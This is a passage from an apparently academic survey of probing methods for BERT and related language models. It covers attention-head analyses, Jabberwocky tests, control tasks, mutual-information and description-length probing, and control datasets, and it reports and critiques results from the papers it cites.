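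The researchers measured diversity with a form of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same. With the other two quantities held constant, each additional bit of entropy was associated with a recovery rate about 8 points lower. If BERT encoded a relation in the same way regardless of the words it connected, the diversity of those words should matter much less. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in the network, so they could not say how much the results would vary between training runs. They also state that nobody has yet proven that the model uses the encoding these probes detect.

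### Attention heads that follow one relation

BERT moves information between words through attention heads. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. For each pair of tokens i and j, a head computes a weight α_ij and uses the weights to produce an output o_i:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The head computes the vectors q, k and v from each token's vector using three learned transformations. The weights for token i add up to one, and a large α_ij means the head's output at i consists mostly of information from j.

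Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used these weights directly, without training a probe. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the attention head's prediction and checked whether the two had a given relation in the Penn Treebank. They tried both directions, from dependent to governing word and the reverse. For each relation, their baseline picks the word at the fixed offset that works best, such as the next word. The table gives the best attention head for each relation, numbered by layer and then by head.

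| Relation | Example | Attention head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* with *letters* | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | *letters* with *open* | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | *were* with *opened* | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | *her* with *letters* | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | *Paris* with *from* | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
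| Noun modifying a noun | *city* with *centre* | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Preposition | *from* with *letters* | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Subject | *letters* with *arrive* | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Head 8-10 finds the verb for most direct objects although the distance between them varies, so position alone can't account for its accuracy. For a noun that modifies another noun, the best head does no better than picking the next word. For subjects, the best head beats the baseline by only 13 points, even though subject-verb agreement is a common test of BERT's syntax.

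Some heads might match a relation by accident, since there are 144 heads and two directions to choose from. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar search over the 384 heads of BERT-large and a copy with random weights. The best random heads reached only 11% to 22% on the reported relations, while trained heads reached 86.4% on objects and 60.7% on subjects. Fixed-offset baselines scored about 40% on both. Picking the best of many heads therefore doesn't explain the results. On adjectives, however, the trained heads' 84.0% was only about 5 points above the fixed-offset baseline.

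Neither study found a head that tracks whole trees. Clark and colleagues' best single head was only 8 points above the baseline across all relations. Htut and colleagues used each head's weights to build a maximum spanning tree, the tree that connects all the words with the highest total attention. They supplied the correct root, which gave the heads a small advantage, but the trees were still not much better than a chain linking each word to the next.

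Clark and colleagues also trained a probe that combines all 144 heads, and it found the word on which a given word depends 61% of the time. Adding GloVe vectors for the two words, so that the probe could rely on different heads for different words, raised this to 77%. The same design scored 30% when every weight above BERT's starting vectors was random. A small network given only GloVe vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%, so attention weights by themselves did little better than a method that didn't use BERT. The larger gain, to 77%, came from combining attention with the identity of the words.

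Attention weights are part of BERT's own computation, unlike a probe's matrix, but a large weight can still have little effect on the output. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a text segment. Clark and colleagues estimated from gradients that small changes in this attention would barely alter BERT's word predictions. They suspected that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, for example, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator.

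Clark and colleagues considered it an important finding if a head had learned a syntactic relation, even if the model didn't always use that head in an application. They did not claim to explain BERT's predictions.

### Jabberwocky probing

The trees may also be less purely syntactic than they look. A probe trained on ordinary sentences could link *arrive* to *letters* instead of *Paris* because letters often arrive and cities don't. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested for this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in parsed English sentences with invented words in the same grammatical form, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". *The letters from Paris arrive late* might become *The glonds from Paris vorb late*. This removes most of the clues from word meaning but keeps the tree the same.

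They trained two kinds of probe on representations of ordinary sentences from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on both ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences. They scored the first, the structural probe, by distance correlation. The second, the perceptron probe, learns the same kind of distance function but is trained to produce the correct spanning tree instead of the correct distances. They scored it by UUAS.

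With the perceptron probe, the three models' UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on Jabberwocky sentences. Only the words had changed, so a substantial part of the original score depended on familiar words. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher on these sentences than the best comparable baseline, which combined static word vectors with word-position vectors. The probe was therefore also extracting a good deal of contextual information that didn't depend on knowing the words.

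The structural probe gave a less favourable result. The baseline is a tree made of the most common links for a sentence of that length, regardless of its words. BERT's distance correlation exceeded this baseline by 0.078 on ordinary sentences and by 0.037 on Jabberwocky sentences. The 53% reduction that the paper reports is in BERT's lead over the baseline, while BERT's correlation itself fell by only 0.041. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, and GPT-2 scored slightly below a simple chain linking each word to the next.

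The small size of BERT's lead on ordinary sentences is at least as important as the reduction. A baseline that ignores the words can do well partly because there are few trees to choose from. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels of the treebank's annotation scheme raises the number to over a billion.

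One reply is that invented words disrupt BERT itself. BERT's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the vector for the first piece, whereas Hewitt and Manning had averaged the vectors of all the pieces. The first piece of *glonds* might not include the plural ending, so some of the drop could come from this choice. More of it could come from BERT processing words absent from its training data.

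Alternatively, BERT may still encode the tree of a Jabberwocky sentence, but in a way that a probe trained on ordinary sentences doesn't detect. Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the probes may be at fault. They write that a fair test of BERT would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they didn't have enough invented words to do this. They conclude only that these probes use clues from meaning and that researchers shouldn't cite them as evidence about syntax.

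In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced each content word with a real word, rather than an invented one, that appears in the same syntactic context elsewhere in the treebank. They also corrected details such as *a* and *an*. Annotators judged 78.2% of the resulting English sentences grammatical, compared with 35.9% for an earlier method. Probes on a multilingual version of BERT still lost some accuracy on these sentences but kept most of it. Arps and colleagues concluded that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

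The result suggests that unfamiliar words are not the only cause of the drop Maudslay and Cotterell found, although the models and probes differ. It doesn't completely answer the objection about unnatural input, because the new sentences were still nonsense and multilingual BERT assigned most of them lower probabilities than the originals. Arps and colleagues also cite behavioural work by Lasri and colleagues, which found that BERT gets number agreement right in nonsense sentences only when their structure is simple. In another of their experiments, nonsense reduced BERT's accuracy on agreement more than people's.

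If BERT itself handles grammar less well in nonsense sentences, a lower probe score may partly reflect a real change in the model. The reply would then be partly right, but it wouldn't support the claim that BERT encodes syntax separately from meaning, because how BERT encodes sentence structure would depend partly on whether the words make sense together.

### The polar probe

The structural probe finds which words are linked but not the type of relation between them. The polar probe extends it by also using the direction from one transformed vector to another to identify that type. Researchers first applied the polar probe to syntax, in 2024. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) applied it to semantic relations in models newer than BERT, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

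They wrote short descriptions of arrangements in five domains, including family trees, metro maps and objects on a grid. In a grid description, for example, the ball might be left of the plane and below the shirt. They randomised the order of the statements, listed all the objects again at the end, and probed the objects' vectors in this final list, so the distance between two objects in the text didn't indicate whether they were related. The probe learns a matrix B, as before, and a typical direction p_r for each type of relation r. It identifies the type from the angle between p_r and the difference of the two transformed vectors.

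In the middle layers, the correlation between predicted and actual distances reached about 0.80, and the corresponding score for relation types was about 0.50 to 0.70. Both were near zero when the model's weights were random. The scores fell when the descriptions contained more objects and when the names were not in the probe's training data, but they remained well above chance.

The study then tested whether the encoding affects the model's answers. The researchers converted p_r back into a direction v in the model's own vector space and added a multiple of it to the vector of the object that was the correct answer to a question:

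h ← h + α s v

Here α sets the strength of the change, and s is either +1 or −1. In the middle layers, adding the direction made the correct answer more probable, and subtracting it made the answer less probable. This goes beyond decoding because changing the encoding changed the output. General damage to the vectors is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have lowered the correct answer's probability in both cases.

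But the study compared only these two conditions. It reports no control with a random direction of the same length or with the direction for a different relation. The original direction might therefore make any object a more likely answer, regardless of the relation in the question. A better test would add this direction to the vector of a wrong object and check whether the model's answer switches to that object for questions about this relation but not for others.

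The intervention also tests only half of the proposed code, because it moves vectors along the directions for relation types. There is weaker evidence that distance, the half that comes from the structural probe, affects the answers. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that Llama gave the correct answer a lower score when the probe made more errors about the type of relation, but they found no such correlation for errors about which objects were related.

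## What a probe's accuracy does and does not measure

Elazar and colleagues' part-of-speech probe scored 92.34% on BERT's last-layer vectors, far above the majority baseline of 31.76%. This score doesn't measure how much BERT contributed, because a probe that only identifies each word can usually guess its part of speech.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured two stronger baselines on ELMo. One used only its initial word vectors, and the other passed those vectors through layers with random weights instead of trained ones. The table shows the probes' accuracy. Its last two columns are for the first layer above the word vectors.

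| Task | Word vectors only (%) | Random layer (%) | Trained layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Phrase type | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Entity type | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Relation | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

A score of about 92% can therefore mean different things. On entity types, static word vectors reach it without any context. On semantic roles, it is almost 11 points above the word vectors' score and 7.5 above the random layer's. On parts of speech, word vectors get 8.7% of the labels wrong, the random layer roughly halves that error, and training halves it again. These figures don't apply directly to BERT's 92.34%, which comes from a different model, set of labels and probe, but they show why that score should be compared with its own baselines.

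### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the vectors and changed the labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, whereas the baselines above change the vectors and keep the task. They were concerned that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from vectors that preserve the input, so its accuracy partly measures the probe's own learning. Their experiments used ELMo, not BERT.

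To build a control task for parts of speech, they took every distinct word in the Penn Treebank and drew one of the 45 labels for it at random, with the same label frequencies as in the real data. Every occurrence of the word then gets that label, whatever the sentence. *Letters* might become a determiner throughout the corpus, and *Paris* an adverb. If C(v) is the label drawn for the word v, the correct answer for the word x_i at position i is

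y_i = C(x_i)

They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels and tested it on other sentences. Grammar and meaning don't help to predict a random label, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall the label. For words absent from the training data it can only guess. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

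(Elazar and colleagues later used "selectivity" for a different check, in which they restored a removed property as explicit labels.) The results for ELMo's first layer were as follows.

| Part-of-speech probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
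| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

For the linear probe, selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and for the multi-layer probe with 1,000 hidden units it is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

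Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for finding which word each word depends on. It randomly assigns each distinct word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might still choose the more complex probe, because the simpler one apparently could not extract some information about syntax.

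Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. The linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on a random network. Judged by these scores alone, the second layer seems to add almost nothing to random mixing. But on random labels, the probe scored only 65.2% with the second layer, against 75.7% with the random network. Words were harder to identify from the second layer, yet the probe did slightly better there on real parts of speech, presumably because it relied more on something ELMo had learned.

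A control task measures how well a probe can memorise words, not how much it relied on memorising in the real task. A probe with low selectivity may still have found a genuine encoding of parts of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on the words, and the vectors contain information about which word is present, so the labels can correspond to something in the vectors. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that they cannot, and that any success must therefore come from the probe alone.

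### The argument for the strongest probe

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. They argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between a property and a representation, so the best probe is the most accurate one.

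Let T be a token's label and R its vector. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the label for someone who knows only how common each label is. H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who also has the vector. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, because that requires the true probability of every label given every vector. A probe q supplies estimated probabilities, and its average loss in bits, H_q(T | R), is never lower than the true value. Therefore

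I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In their English data, for example, the entropy of part-of-speech labels was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the label. A weaker probe would have a higher loss and give a lower, less accurate estimate, so restricting the probe seems to make the measurement worse.

Another result is more awkward for probing as a whole. By the data-processing inequality, no function c can add information about T to its input:

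I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

BERT computes its vectors from a sentence S, so the vectors cannot hold more information about the labels than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that no two sentences give the same vectors, which is plausible because vectors of real numbers have far more possible values than there are sentences. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, and applying the inequality to that recovery shows that the sentence cannot hold more information than the vectors. The two amounts must be equal:

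I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

If probing measures mutual information, researchers know the answer in advance. A perfect probe would measure how predictable parts of speech are from English sentences, without showing anything about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless wanted a baseline. Where a control task randomises the labels, their control function reduces the representation. It maps BERT's vector to the word's identity and then to a static vector for that word, which discards the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

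G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They estimated it for eleven languages with the multilingual version of BERT, using fastText for the static vectors. For each estimate they trained 50 networks of different sizes and kept the best. The table shows a selection, including the largest gain for each task and the largest loss. All values are in bits.

| Task and language | H(T) | Loss with fastText | Loss with BERT | Gain |
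|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT's vectors outperformed fastText's on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels they did so in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the label's entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline. But gains look small as a share of the total entropy when static vectors already remove most of it. In English, BERT removed 41% of the uncertainty that fastText left about parts of speech and 55% of what it left about dependency labels.

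The negative gains are harder to reconcile with the theory, because a true gain can never be below zero. They arise because a real probe must learn from limited data, and in Turkish it learned more from fastText's vectors than from BERT's. Even with the strongest probes Pimentel and colleagues could train, the scores depended on how easily a probe could extract the information. They acknowledged this and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but didn't offer one.

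Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. A word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. Memorising words therefore lowers a probe's selectivity, although knowing a language includes remembering a great many words. Hewitt and Liang had found that their multi-layer probe tended to mislabel singular names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in a company's name, as plurals. They suggested that a less selective probe might give a less faithful picture of the model. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the multi-layer probe was still more accurate overall than the more selective one.

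### Is learning the task different from reading the vectors?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same framework to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true label probabilities given the vector, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's probabilities are from them. H(T) is fixed, so a researcher who sees only the loss cannot tell whether a low loss results from vectors that carry much information about the labels or from a probe that has learned the task well.

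Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that the control task and the control function are nearly equivalent. If researchers measure both in bits of loss, each has an error equal to the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. With perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by quantities that don't affect the choice of probe.

Perfect randomisation here means that the control labels are independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because each one depends on the word. If they were independent, a probe could not have predicted 92.8% of them from the vectors. A probe's result on the control task therefore still depends on how well it memorises words, which the derivation treats as irrelevant.

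The two criteria also agreed only weakly in the experiment. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They described the criteria as highly agreeing because these values are similar to the correlations between accuracy and loss as measures of the same control, but those were also very low, between 0.06 and 0.18. A more natural reading is that the choice of best probe depends heavily on the control and on whether accuracy or loss is the measure.

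Another reply, *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), questions whether mutual information is the right quantity to measure. It compares a readable document with an encrypted copy. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, since someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, but only the readable one is of much use. Similarly, a table that assigns a different whole number to every sentence has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but BERT puts the information into a form that a simple function can use.

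They therefore used a measure called V-information, which Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It replaces the true uncertainty with the lowest loss that any probe in a chosen family V can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary entropy and the data-processing inequality applies, but processing can increase the usable information when V contains only linear probes. The choice of family is then a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and a result holds only for that family.

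### Description length

Voita and Titov had already proposed a way to include the effort of learning in the score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.015 for p = 0.99. A good probe makes the message short, but Bob needs the probe too.

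With the online code, Alice doesn't have to send it. She first sends a small block of labels without a model. Both of them train the same probe on this block, and she uses it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. For n labels of K kinds, with the blocks ending at positions t_1, t_2, …, t_S = n, the total length is

L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}})

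where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. If a probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks are expensive and the code is long.

The Penn Treebank training set has 950,028 tokens with 45 possible labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.49 bits to encode, and the full set takes about 5.2 million bits. Alice's first block is 0.1% of the data, so it takes about 5,200 bits. With the vectors from ELMo's first layer, the whole online code was 96 kilobits, about 53 times shorter than without a model. For Hewitt and Liang's random labels, it was 515 kilobits.

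Description length's advantage over accuracy is clearest for ELMo's starting word vectors. A large probe scored 93.7% on the real labels and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The code lengths were 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, correctly indicating that the real task is easier. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. The random starting point of training also changed how ELMo's two upper layers ranked by accuracy, but not how they ranked by description length.

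The advantage of code length over accuracy is less obvious for random networks. On parts of speech, the code was 192 kilobits with ELMo's trained first layer and 294 with a random one, which is 53% longer. Accuracy was 97.8% with the trained layer and 95.7% with the random one. Voita and Titov present the gap in code length as a large difference that accuracy hides, but error rates would also have shown a large difference, because the random layer gave almost twice as many errors.

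### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can also mislead when the representation and the baseline contain different information about a property. Suppose the word determines the part of speech for 90 tokens in 100, and a representation encodes the part of speech only for the other 10. A probe on the words gets 90 right, while a probe on the representation gets those 10 right plus some correct guesses. Subtracting the first score from the second gives a large negative number, even though the representation contains all the information that the words lack.

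Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe the baseline B in both conditions:

ordinary comparison: Perf(R) − Perf(B)

conditional probing: Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the representation. In the example, conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = 10.

Conditional probing has been used to test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's second layer does worse than its first on parts of speech partly because it loses word identity. With the ordinary comparison, the first layer had 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the values were 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer's loss of word identity accounted for half of the gap. For dependency labels, the gap shrank less, from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

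The conditional probing study tested RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT, rather than BERT itself. Under the ordinary comparison, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors faded, while the part that depends on context lasted into deeper layers. The method made no difference for entities and sentiment. A property can therefore seem to peak early simply because early layers identify the word more clearly.

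### Neighbouring words in the vectors

All these methods can hold the word constant, but a vector also contains information about the words around it. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained a probe to identify a neighbouring word, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, from a single token's BERT-base vector. It identified the next word 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. The best score was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away. With BERT's starting vectors, the scores were only 6% to 12%.

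This gives probes another way to score well. In *The letters from Paris arrive late*, the vector of *Paris* may contain the information that the previous word is *from*. The probe itself can then learn that a noun after a preposition is usually its object, so BERT needs to encode only the two words, not the grammatical relation. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis.

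The usual controls cannot rule out the possibility that BERT's vectors merely preserve information about neighbouring words, from which the probe works out the label itself. Static word vectors contain no information about the neighbours, so BERT's vectors would beat them even if this were true. A control task tests only whether the probe can memorise labels for individual words. Networks with random weights are a better comparison because they do mix in neighbouring words, but trained vectors might beat theirs merely by preserving the neighbours more clearly.

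Restricting the probe didn't settle the question either. Kunz and Kuhlmann reasoned that if BERT encoded dependencies explicitly, its advantage over static vectors should be greatest when the probe has little training data. They found the opposite. Probes trained on up to 1,024 examples labelled dependencies more accurately from BERT's starting vectors than from layer 6, and layer 6 did better only with more examples. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes learned easy cases, such as *the* being a determiner, faster from the starting vectors.

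In ELMo, the size of the vectors also mattered. Concatenating each word vector with itself, which adds no information, was enough to make the word vectors outperform the first layer when the training set was small. The ranking of two representations can therefore depend on how much data the probe receives. These results are consistent with Voita and Titov's shorter codes for contextual layers, because those codes covered far larger datasets, where the first thousand examples contribute little to the total code length.

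Kunz and Kuhlmann raise the possibility that the hypothesis offers another explanation for the order in which properties appear across BERT's layers. Immediate neighbours are easiest to identify in layers 2 and 3, which would help with parts of speech, and more distant words are easiest to identify in the middle layers, which would help with syntax.

If the context includes the identity and order of every word, the context-only hypothesis leads to Pimentel and colleagues' argument that the sentence already contains everything a probe could find. The hypothesis is informative only because BERT preserves nearby words much better than distant ones and because a small probe can compute only a limited amount from them. Kunz and Kuhlmann agree that results from restricted probes can support conclusions only about how easy a task is to learn from the vectors.

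### Controls in recent studies

Control tasks have become a routine part of probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The method does not support a claim that strong, because a selective probe may still derive the property from neighbouring words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea of control tasks to newer models. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, and a probe could use position to predict success, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

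In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) applied both kinds of control to BERT-base. They studied expressions such as *day to day* and *face to face*, in which a noun repeated around a preposition forms a fixed pattern with its own meaning. The probe, a linear classifier on the vector of *to*, had to distinguish these from lookalikes such as *sticking plastic to plastic*. It was trained on at most 287 examples of each kind, and no noun appeared in both the training and the test data.

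Accuracy exceeded 90% by layer 5. A classifier given only the noun's GloVe vector reached about 68%, so the type of noun is a useful clue but doesn't account for the result. Scivetti and Schneider concluded that their probes were highly selective because a control classifier, trained on random labels for each noun, scored close to chance. But the training and test sets shared no nouns, so memorising labels could not help at test time, and any probe would score near chance on this control. Separating the nouns is already a good safeguard against memorising, and the control adds little.

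The probe's 90% accuracy should also be compared with a majority baseline. Always answering "real" would score about 95%, because real examples of the pattern outnumbered lookalikes by about 20 to 1 in the test data. The probe trained on equal numbers of each, so its training did not favor that answer. A second task provides more convincing evidence. In it, the probe also had to distinguish two meanings of the pattern, succession (*day to day*) and juxtaposition (*face to face*). It correctly identified nearly 80% of the items in each of the three classes, including the lookalikes, while the GloVe classifier averaged about 54%.

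Scivetti and Schneider also changed the word order of real examples, turning *room to room* into *to room room*, and tested the original probe on them without retraining it. In the first three layers, the probe often still accepted the reordered examples. In later layers it mostly rejected them, with the best results at layer 9. By then it was not relying on the words alone, but neighbouring words could still explain part of its success. A verb such as *stick* before the first noun suggests a lookalike, and the vector of *to* may well reveal that verb, which the noun baseline doesn't include.

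Scivetti and Schneider conclude that BERT encodes some knowledge of the construction. Their measurements show that a linear classifier can learn to recognise the pattern from BERT's vectors with a few hundred examples, and much more accurately than from static vectors of the nouns. A well-controlled probe shows that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from a stated baseline, for a given type of probe and amount of training data. It does not show whether BERT uses the property.

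## Evidence that a model can encode a property without using it

A model may encode a property that it does not need. One way to test this is to train a model on data in which the property cannot help, then check whether a probe still finds it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks simpler than BERT.

### Control datasets

The networks learned natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data came from MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. To make tense useless, the researchers kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. In this control dataset, tense cannot help to tell the three answers apart because it never varies. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects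 and one with only singular objects. (Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the probe's labels, whereas control datasets change what the model itself learns from.)

For comparison, they trained the same networks on random MultiNLI samples of equal size, in which the property varied as usual. The simplest network, CBOW, adds up the vectors of a sentence's words. The others are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process the sentence in both directions. They form the sentence vector by averaging the network's states, taking the largest value in each dimension, or keeping only the last state. All the networks started from GloVe word vectors.

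The researchers then froze the networks and trained a probe with one hidden layer on the networks' vectors for other sentences, in which the property did vary. The words that carry the property in the test sentences never appeared in that role in the probe's training data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent. Always guessing one label would score 50.

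| Network | Tense: varied / constant | Subject number: varied / constant | Object number: varied / constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.36 / 82.20 | 76.55 / 75.69 | 75.49 / 74.38 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.93 / 82.79 | 79.53 / 78.81 | 76.11 / 75.48 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.14 / 81.04 | 78.56 / 79.51 | 74.79 / 72.44 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.43 / 78.44 | 81.52 / 78.90 | 72.65 / 72.82 |

Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. A researcher who saw only the probe's 82.79% accuracy on tense might conclude that the network uses tense for the inference task, although doing so would not have helped it in training.

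The control datasets are not perfectly constant. The researchers labelled the sentences automatically, and their method agreed with the standard probing labels on only 88% to 89% of sentences, so some present-tense verbs probably remained in the past-tense data. These verbs seem unlikely to account for nearly all of a 30-point lead over chance.

### Pretrained word vectors and random noise

GloVe is a likely source of the information the probe detects, since its vectors already contain grammatical information before the network is trained on inference. Ravichander and colleagues therefore repeated the training on full MultiNLI with random starting vectors, which the networks adjusted as they learned. For the averaging BiLSTM, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.40% on tense and from 76.53% to 67.68% on subject number. Pretrained vectors thus accounted for about two thirds of the probe's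 accuracy above chance on tense and one third on subject number.

The starting vectors don't account for all of the information the probe finds. With random starting vectors and the control datasets, the probe still scored 61% to 63% on tense, 67% to 71% on subject number and 62% to 64% on object number. These scores were again close to those for networks trained on varied data. Some of the remaining information may survive from the input, as it would in an untrained network, but the study doesn't report scores for one.

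An artificial task removed the influence of pretrained vectors. The inputs were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. A random half of the strings also had a *c* inserted after the first letter, which was irrelevant to the answer. A BiLSTM solved the task perfectly, yet a probe could still tell from the BiLSTM's vectors whether a string contained a *c* 90.3% of the time, against a majority baseline of 50.2%. Smaller networks gave lower probe scores, which suggests that networks with spare capacity tend to retain information they don't need for the task.

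Ravichander and colleagues also tried to make the network discard the *c* by training it against a second classifier for detecting the letter. That classifier finished below its majority baseline, but a new probe trained afterwards still detected the *c* at least 94.5% of the time at every setting they tried. The second classifier's failure was therefore poor evidence that the network had discarded the information.

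The study left transformers for future work, and its results cannot show that BERT does not use tense. Information about tense helps BERT predict verb forms during pretraining. The results apply more directly to a BERT model fine-tuned for another task. Its vectors may encode tense because pretraining required it, just as the BiLSTM's vectors encoded tense largely because of GloVe, and a probe's score would not show whether the new task also requires it.

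### Layers that matter in fine-tuning

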